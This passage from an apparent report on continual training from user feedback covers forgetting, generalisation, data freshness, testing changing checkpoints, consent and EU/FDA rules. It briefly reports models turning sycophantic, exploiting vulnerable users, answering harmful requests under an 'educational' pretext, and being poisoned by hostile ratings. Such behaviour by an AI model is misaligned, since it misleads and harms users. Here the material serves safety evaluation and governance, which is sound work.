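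| Fixed responses from other models | SFT | SimPO |

The two methods that used fresh responses preserved old abilities better than the two that used fixed ones. Since 1–0 REINFORCE amounts to training the model to imitate its own correct answers, the advantage came from the fresh data, not from learning from failures.

A fixed dataset can limit forgetting as well as RL does if its answers are close to what the model would have written. In the image classifier, SFT on the correct labels closest to the model's own outputs caused less forgetting than RL, and SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL. But calculating those closest labels was possible only because the task was simple.

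In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in larger models. Their SFT models imitated correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. In the table, the first number is the gain on the trained task and the second is the average drop on other tasks, including two safety tests. Both are in percentage points, and a negative drop is an improvement.

| Trained task | Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO |
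|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

SFT taught instruction following better than RL did, so RL's advantage was mainly that the models kept more of their earlier abilities. Some of the measured forgetting may reflect a change in how the model responds rather than a loss of ability. After SFT on arithmetic puzzles, Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, fell from 41.6% to zero, possibly because the model was treating every request as a puzzle. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little retraining restored abilities that seemed lost.

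Forgetting also depended on how fresh the data was. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on correct answers sampled once from the starting model caused severe forgetting. Sampling new answers at the start of each pass through the data almost eliminated it, even though the training was still plain SFT. This is encouraging for training loops that work in batches, provided the model changes only a little between batches.

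KL distance was a weaker predictor of forgetting in these experiments, with a correlation of 0.52. A 1-billion-parameter Llama learning general knowledge moved further from its starting point when it imitated the larger Llama than when it imitated its own answers (48.4 against 39.3), but it forgot less (28.9 points against 34.6).

The choice of teacher also affects forgetting. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained two models on answers from Qwen3-32B. Gemma 3 12B forgot much more broadly than Qwen3-14B, whose own style is presumably closer to the teacher's. In the same study, the Qwen model trained by SFT even beat the RL models on a set of hard science questions. Changing the subject matter of the data is a less reliable way to reduce forgetting. *CapTrack* (2026) replaced legal training data with a general instruction dataset and found no consistent benefit.

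### Forgetting over many rounds

Those experiments trained a model on one task, whereas a staged loop keeps training it. In *RL Forgets!*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on five tasks in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. They chose datasets released in 2025, which the models were less likely to have seen. Standard RL caused catastrophic forgetting too. A KL penalty did not prevent it and made new tasks harder to learn.

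The penalty failed because it was calculated on prompts from the current task, while the damage occurred on earlier ones. Luo and colleagues prove that the loss on an old task is at most

$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\text{KL}}},$$

where $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ is the maximum length of a response in tokens, and $\bar D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average KL distance per token on the *old* task. For 200-token answers scored 0 or 1, a distance of 0.0001 per token guarantees a loss of no more than 10 percentage points. In a loop with real users, common requests recur in every round, so the penalty covers them. It does little for an ability that nobody happened to use that week.

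The order in which a model learns from its own successes can cause forgetting, even when the set of prompts doesn't change. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) saved the successful responses from RL runs with models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, then trained fresh copies on them by SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama learning to code, the ordered version gained an average of 41.8 points, counting each problem at its best moment during training, but lost 12.4 of them by the end, for a net gain of 29.4. The shuffled version gained 37.5 and lost 4.3, for a net gain of 33.2.

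The shuffled data caused less forgetting in all six experiments and gave higher final accuracy in four. This is an advantage of fixed data, because a developer can't shuffle responses that the model hasn't written yet. Mixing earlier successes into each new batch reduced forgetting in all six experiments, though final accuracy fell slightly in three.

Results also conflict for SDPO, the self-distillation method that can learn from follow-up messages. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that SDPO balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO when trained on a coding benchmark. But Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found that SDPO led to more forgetting than GRPO in continual training and could even collapse. Because the model is its own teacher, it can reinforce its own quirks, so fresh data alone doesn't make repeated training safe.

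### Generalisation

Besides forgetting, controlled comparisons have examined generalisation, which is whether a model can apply what it learned to situations that differ from its training. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an 11-billion-parameter Llama that could process images. In one task, the model had to use arithmetic on the values of four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model navigated city streets using compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. The table gives accuracy under the new rules.

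| Task | Before | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

"SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes" became a slogan, but the RL gains on the card game were small. Chu and colleagues also started RL from a model that had already been through SFT, because they found that SFT was necessary to stabilise the format of the model's answers.

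Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card experiment, added a box-pushing puzzle, and traced most of SFT's failure to the prompts. They told models trained to answer "up" and "down" to use numbers, but still scored the answers by the old rule. The models did almost as well as on the original task, which showed that they could still solve the puzzles but had learned to ignore instructions that never varied in training. Varying the instructions during training fixed this, and adding worked reasoning helped the models solve harder puzzles. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL.

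Training in some earlier tests may also have stopped too soon. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on 20,480 maths problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, its performance outside maths had improved little or got worse. After eight passes, its score on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%, and on coding from 37.5% to 55.1%. Training on lower-quality solutions instead reduced these scores to 38.4% and 20.4%. However, training on the good solutions also made the model more willing to answer harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the answer was for educational purposes.

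The most direct challenge to RL's apparent advantage comes from giving both methods the same amount of data. RL typically samples several answers to each prompt, while SFT is often given only one in these comparisons. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and tested it on 12 tasks in other areas. RL, with eight answers per prompt, raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per prompt did worse, but it nearly caught up when given about 39,000 correct answers, as many as RL had produced. Adding 98,000 incorrect answers closed the remaining gap, perhaps because many contained useful steps.

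SFT beat RL when 90% of its training examples came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger Qwen model. So SFT can generalise at least as well as RL, but the best examples existed only because someone had already run RL. Lin and colleagues also took their worked reasoning from an RL-trained model. Developers may therefore do best to use RL to find good answers and then use SFT to train models on them, as DeepSeek did with R1.

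### Fresh and fixed preference data

Anthropic's weekly rounds of preference training in 2022 were an early sign that fresh comparisons help, and *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) lists three later studies that support this. More recent experiments isolate the effect better. *CroCo* (2026) trained the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM with DPO on pairs of its own responses, which improved results in 10 of 14 settings. With pairs written by aya-3B and everything else unchanged, gains were at most 1.7 points and often zero or slightly negative. *CroCo* attributes the gap to the source of the responses rather than their quality, but aya-3B is a much smaller model, so quality may also have differed.

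*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) varied how often the model wrote new responses, whereas the previous experiment varied who wrote them. A 7-billion-parameter model learned to reason more briefly by imitating its own correct, short answers. In one version, the model generated new answers continually. In the other, it generated enough answers for 50 training steps at a time, trained on that fixed set, and repeated this seven times. The paper concludes that fresh data, more than the choice of RL objective, explains why such training works.

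Training a model on its own fresh responses still can't teach it what it never produces. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes this limit for preference training in general, and it fits the earlier finding that a weak model benefits more from other models' answers at first. Using fresh responses also takes more work, because raters or a reward model must judge them throughout training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses a compromise in which the model generates one batch of responses before training and the developer mixes them with existing data.

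Paid raters or a reward model can judge fresh responses as well as users can, so these results support frequent sampling, not user feedback in particular. In the closest direct comparison of users and paid raters, from BlenderBot, a reward model trained on crowdworkers' labels was more accurate than one trained on a larger number of user ratings. That result covers only the reward models, not chatbots trained with each kind of label.

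### How many interactions a loop needs

User feedback is cheap per item, but a small improvement in a rare signal takes a great many items to detect. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level. If the signal's rate changes from $p_1$ to $p_2$, each version needs about

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

interactions. The table applies this to a 5% relative improvement in three signals, with illustrative starting rates. The last column assumes a product with 10,000 interactions a day, divided equally between two versions.

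| Signal | Change in rate | Interactions per version | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reaction | 0.100% to 0.105% | 6.4 million | 3.5 years |
| Dissatisfied follow-up | 10% to 9.5% | 55,000 | 11 days |
| Accepted code suggestion | 25% to 26.25% | 19,000 | 4 days |

These figures hold only if every interaction is independent. If each user contributes ten interactions, and interactions from the same user have a correlation of 0.05, the developer needs 45% more interactions, or 9.3 million per version for hearts. Detecting an improvement half as large takes roughly four times as many interactions in every case.

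By the same method, paid raters who compare two versions' answers side by side could detect a 52% preference for one of them with about 4,900 comparisons. This takes fewer responses than counting hearts because every comparison produces a verdict, while only 1 response in 1,000 receives a heart. A 52% preference isn't equivalent to a 5% rise in hearts, but it is the only one of the two that a small company can measure. If the company relied on hearts without enough traffic, it could run the loop for months without knowing whether any round had helped.

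The comparison of compute use is less one-sided. Lambert reports that the RL run for Beam used about 7.1 million GPU-hours for more than 100 million attempts, or at most about four GPU-minutes each. In a live loop, the attempts come from requests the company has to answer anyway, but the company must also log them, test every checkpoint and leave training hardware idle while users react. Preparing data for SFT can also take extra compute. Hou and colleagues sampled up to 128 answers to a question to obtain one correct example.

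### What a fixed dataset offers

One-off fine-tuning produces one model, which the developer can test for as long as necessary before releasing it. Its faults are also easier to trace. A developer who suspects that certain examples made the model flatter users can remove them, retrain and see whether the flattery disappears. In staged training, removing examples from the second round would have produced a different third checkpoint. Users would have reacted to it differently, and the developer can't collect those reactions afterwards.

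Experts can also judge things that users can't. For example, a pharmacist can judge whether an answer about taking two medicines together is right, while the patient who asked can judge only whether it was clear. A thousand reliable labels are more useful than a million thumbs up if users consistently approve of the wrong answer.

Developers can use fixed data for preference training and RL as well as imitation. *OffSeeker* (2026) trained a research agent with DPO to avoid the cost of online RL. For each task, it paired the two best attempts with the two worst, which gave about 21,000 pairs after filtering. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026) argues that RL on a fixed dataset is more stable and generates samples faster, but that the best examples in the dataset generally limit how good the model can become. A static model also goes out of date and keeps any mistake its developers didn't anticipate.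 Shenfeld and colleagues want models to become long-lived agents that adapt to new needs, which a single round of training can't provide.

### Options between the two

A developer can learn from users without training continuously. For example, it could leave a model unchanged for three months while it collects logs, then remove unreliable ratings, ask experts to check a sample, and retrain. Filtering is essential because imitating raw logs can make a model much worse, as the SFT check on WildFeedback showed. If the developer shuffles the new logs together with the old ones and restarts from the same base model, it avoids both the forgetting that Shen and colleagues measured and the compounding of the KL penalty across rounds. However, the data is staler, and users may encounter the same mistakes for up to three months before the model is retrained.

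The developer can also improve the system around the model without changing the weights, so the model can't forget anything. If users keep complaining that an agent writes dates in the wrong format, a line in its instructions may be enough. If the agent often edits the wrong file, a tool could ask for confirmation first. Engineers can read such changes, test them separately and undo them in minutes. In the OpenClaw-RL experiments, when each simulated user had a separate model, keeping notes about the user worked about as well as training.

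As notes accumulate, the model has more text to process on every request. An extra 500 tokens of instructions on 10 million requests a day adds 5 billion tokens daily. Notes also work only for lessons that someone can put into words and the model can already follow. Training can later move some of these lessons into the weights. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) put an expert's demonstration in the prompt and trained the model to respond the same way without it. The model learned new tasks better than with supervised fine-tuning and forgot much less. A developer could therefore try a lesson as a note first, and train on it only after the note has proved useful.

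## Testing, consent and law for a model that keeps changing

A safety test describes only the checkpoint tested. If a developer leaves a model unchanged for a year, a test from the first month still describes it at the end. Cursor's live training produced a new version of Composer about every five hours, so an outside laboratory that took two weeks to evaluate one checkpoint would publish results for a version about 67 releases old. Because each round changes the model only slightly, those results would still tell readers something about the current version, but nobody could determine how much from the results alone.

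### How small losses add up

A developer can't repeat every test in depth every five hours. The practical alternative is to check that each new checkpoint isn't noticeably worse than the one before, but small declines can add up. Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be almost as good as the last, a series of approvals can end with a drug much worse than the first. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated bio-creep for medical software whose manufacturer keeps proposing updates, in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*.

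In their simulations, an update was acceptable if it improved at least one of two accuracy measures and lowered the other by no more than 5 percentage points. In one series, each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. The table applies these changes to an assistant that initially refuses 90% of dangerous requests and answers 90% of harmless ones.

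| Release | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% | – | – |
| 1 | 87.5% | 91.25% | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | 88.75% | 88.75% | Pass | Fail |
| 20 | 77.5% | 77.5% | Pass | Fail |

Each of the 20 releases passes when the developer compares it with its predecessor, but by the last one the assistant has lost 12.5 points on both measures. With a new release every five hours, 20 releases take about four days.

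Comparing every release with the original would have stopped the second one, but this rule can also fail. In another of Feng and colleagues' simulations, the software improved for 15 updates and then alternated between long declines and recoveries. The declining versions still beat the weak original, so a policy of comparing updates only with the original did about as badly as approving everything. The policies that controlled bio-creep compared each update with all the versions approved before it. A developer could approximate this by comparing each update with both the original release and the best version so far.

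Chance errors also add up. Suppose every candidate is slightly worse than the rules allow, and each has a 5% chance of passing its test by luck. Over 30 independent rounds, or about a week at Cursor's pace, the chance that at least one gets through is 79%. Feng and colleagues addressed this by limiting the average number of bad approvals. One of their policies allowed 0.2 per 15 updates, or roughly a 1.3% chance of error per test. This stricter standard is practical. To have an 80% chance of showing that a 95% pass rate hasn't dropped by a full point, a developer needs about 5,900 test prompts per version at the 5% level and 8,900 at the 1.3% level. But the stricter standard also slows down good updates. When the software alternated between improving and declining, comparing each version only with the last one gave the best average accuracy, because each test was easier to pass.

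### Hidden tests and changing users

A developer who tests with the same prompts every round will gradually select checkpoints that happen to do well on those prompts. Feng and colleagues avoided this by testing each update only on data collected after the manufacturer had proposed it. An assistant's developer could similarly draw new prompts from traffic, have experts judge the answers, and retire the prompts after use. The developer would also have to keep the prompts out of the training data, which Cursor failed to do with its own codebase.

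Fresh prompts create another difficulty because people's requests change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier guarantees hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. An assistant gets more homework questions in term time and more tax questions in spring, so its score can fall even if the model hasn't changed. The developer therefore has to rerun the old checkpoint on the new prompts rather than rely on its old score.

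Sometimes there is no correct answer to test against. Feng and colleagues give the example of a blood test for cancer. The result affects what doctors and patients do next, so it may be impossible to observe what would have happened without it. Advice from an assistant has the same effect. If it talks someone out of leaving a job, nobody can observe what would have happened if they had left.

### Staged release and rollback

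Offline tests miss some faults, so a cautious developer gives a new checkpoint to a few users first. This works poorly for rare harms when the training cycle is short. Suppose a product handles 10 million conversations a day and sends 1% of them to the new checkpoint. If the checkpoint does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, the developer has a 19% chance of seeing at least one case in five hours, and over 99.9% in a week. A developer could still train every five hours on the small group's reactions, but wait a week before releasing each checkpoint to everyone else.

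Rollback requires a saved checkpoint and, ideally, a trigger fixed in advance, such as a specified rise in complaints. Restoring the old weights doesn't remove the bad checkpoint's data from the logs. Users' reactions to that checkpoint may already have shaped the reward model, so the developer also has to discard the data and retrain the reward model. A rollback also doesn't help people who have already acted on bad advice.

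Developers have committed to some of these measures. After its failed GPT-4o release, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and in some cases to run early trials with volunteers. Cursor tests each checkpoint before release, though it hasn't specified which earlier version serves as the baseline. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, comes closest to addressing repeated updates. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models should run lighter evaluations at trigger points they define, such as after a set time or amount of further training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code that summer, and Meta declined. None of these commitments requires comparison with a fixed early version, the measure the simulations most clearly support.

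### What users have agreed to

Training on people's conversations also requires their permission. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking users of its consumer plans whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes this as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic may now use the data unless a user turns the setting off. According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), existing users had to choose by 8 October to keep using Claude. Anthropic keeps conversations for five years if the user agrees to training and for 30 days if not.

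OpenAI also trains on individuals' ChatGPT conversations by default, according to its *What if I want to keep my history on*. When Cursor's Privacy Mode is off, the company may train on a user's code, prompts and editor actions, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. Martisiute (2026) reports in *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide* that individuals choose the setting when they sign up, and admits to having allowed training by accident. These were Cursor's terms in mid-2026, before it became Grok Build.

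| | Individual accounts | Effect of refusing | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Training on unless the user turns it off | Covers new chats, and stored chats in future training runs | Outside the consumer terms |
| ChatGPT | Training on unless the user turns it off | Covers new conversations | Training off by default |
| Cursor | User chooses at sign-up | Covers the user's code | Privacy Mode on by default for teams |

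Google's Gemini uses conversations by default too, according to Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026), a French guide to chatbot settings. Meta's rules differ between countries, and people in the EU can object to the use of their data.

The opt-outs have exceptions. Anthropic may use conversations that its safety systems flag to train models for its safeguards team, even if the user has opted out. When a user clicks thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's identity and may train on it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* The page doesn't make this conditional on the training setting, so a user who has refused training may still supply a training example by rating a response. Anthropic doesn't use Claude's incognito chats to improve its models. OpenAI may keep a copy of a temporary chat for up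 to 30 days for safety purposes.

These defaults influence what a model learns. If companies rarely share their data, the model learns mainly from individuals, whose requests and standards may be different. Cursor's paying teams, for example, probably include many of the programmers who work on large, old codebases, where careless edits do the most damage. Privacy Mode keeps their code out of training unless their administrators allow it. Users who opt out of training also still get the new checkpoints, including any that the developer is testing.

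### Why the weights are hard to correct

People who change their minds about sharing their data can stop its future use but can't undo past use. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that the data stay in models already trained and in training runs already started. If a developer retrains every few months, someone who regrets sharing a conversation may have weeks to withdraw it, but on a five-hour cycle the model could be trained on it the same day.

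Removing one person's influence is difficult because later training builds on it. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and each round of training moves it halfway to the average of what users want. In the first round, Ana wants 4 and Ben wants 0, so the average is 2 and the weight moves to 1. Ana then leaves, and in the second round Ben's feedback moves the weight back to 0.5. Without Ana, it would have stayed at 0. If the developer subtracts the 1 point that Ana's feedback added, the weight becomes −0.5, which is as far from 0 as before.

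With one weight, the developer could work out the proper correction. A language model has billions, and each update depends on all of them, so the only sure method is to go back to a checkpoint from before Ana's data arrived and retrain without it. This is expensive for any model, and in a loop it doesn't fully remove her influence, because her feedback also affected the outputs that later users reacted to. Her ratings may also have been used to train a reward model, in which case they influence every policy trained with it.

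One person normally has a tiny effect on a model with millions of users, but the effect can be larger, as in the experiment where about 100 hostile ratings planted false financial news. Storing what a model learns from each user separately makes it much easier to remove, because a developer can delete that user's notes, or a LoRA adapter trained only on that user, without changing the shared weights.

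### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has two provisions for systems that continue to learn after release, both limited to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Article 15 of the text adopted in 2024 covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become inputs for its later operation. Providers must eliminate or reduce the risk of such loops as far as possible and take suitable measures against any that remain. For example, if a hiring tool that learned from recruiters' decisions ranked older applicants low, recruiters would interview fewer of them, and the tool would then learn from the resulting lack of successful older hires.

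Article 43 requires a high-risk system to go through a conformity assessment before it reaches the market, and again after any substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn, however, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the first assessment. A provider could therefore plan to retrain the hiring tool monthly within stated limits on accuracy and bias. Extending the tool later to score video interviews would fall outside that plan.

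Neither provision applies yet. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments were in force by late July. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, exam grading and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

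Even then, the high-risk rules will cover a recruitment service built on the models behind Meta AI or ChatGPT, but not those assistants or a coding agent in ordinary use, since casual conversation and programming aren't on the list. Two other parts of the Act apply more broadly. The ban on harmful manipulation has applied to all AI systems since February 2025, and could in principle cover a model that had learned to exploit vulnerable users, if it caused significant harm. The chapter on general-purpose models covers the large models behind these assistants. It has applied since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026.

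The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on that chapter treat further training by the original provider as part of the same model's life, so the provider has to keep its documentation up to date but doesn't start again. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. Cursor probably passed that threshold with Composer 1.5, because post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model had. One five-hour round of live training would fall far below it. Because the test measures only compute, a small update that made an assistant far more sycophantic wouldn't trigger it.

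### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can already approve changes to a medical device before they happen. A law passed in December 2022 allows it to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. The plans are optional. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) contains the current guidance for devices that use AI.

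A plan has three parts. The first lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second sets out how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass criteria fixed in advance. The third is an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of the previous version, shows that plans may include changes that software makes automatically, which the FDA calls continuous learning. For these, FDA staff suggest clear limits on how far the updates can go.

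In the FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), staff discussed a hypothetical imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining for speed as long as accuracy stays above a set level. A retrained version is 20% faster and statistically equivalent in accuracy, so the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA again. Using the system with a different dose of the imaging drug needs a new application, because the plan doesn't mention this change and it could affect safety. The FDA also recommends telling users what has changed and how the current version performs, information that few chatbot users ever get.

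To address bio-creep, the guidance recommends that the manufacturer compare each modified version with the device as it was before any modifications, and consider the combined effect of all the changes. If another manufacturer seeks clearance by showing that its product is equivalent to the device, it must compare the product with the version that preceded the planned changes. These comparisons protect the original standard but not later improvements. As in Feng and colleagues' second simulation, a device could improve greatly over several years and then lose most of the gain while still matching the original, unless the plan's own criteria rule that out.

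The FDA's system covers only medical devices, and whether software counts as one depends largely on what the manufacturer intends it for. A general assistant doesn't become a device just because someone asks it about a rash. But its developer could voluntarily write the same kind of plan. "Make responses that users prefer" would be too vague, since almost any change could qualify. A workable plan might allow training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to adjust tone, provided that the new checkpoint endorses no more false claims on hidden tests than either the original release or the best version since. Any other change in behavior that resulted from the training, such as ending conversations early or asking fewer questions, would be outside the plan, and the developer would have to justify it separately before release.
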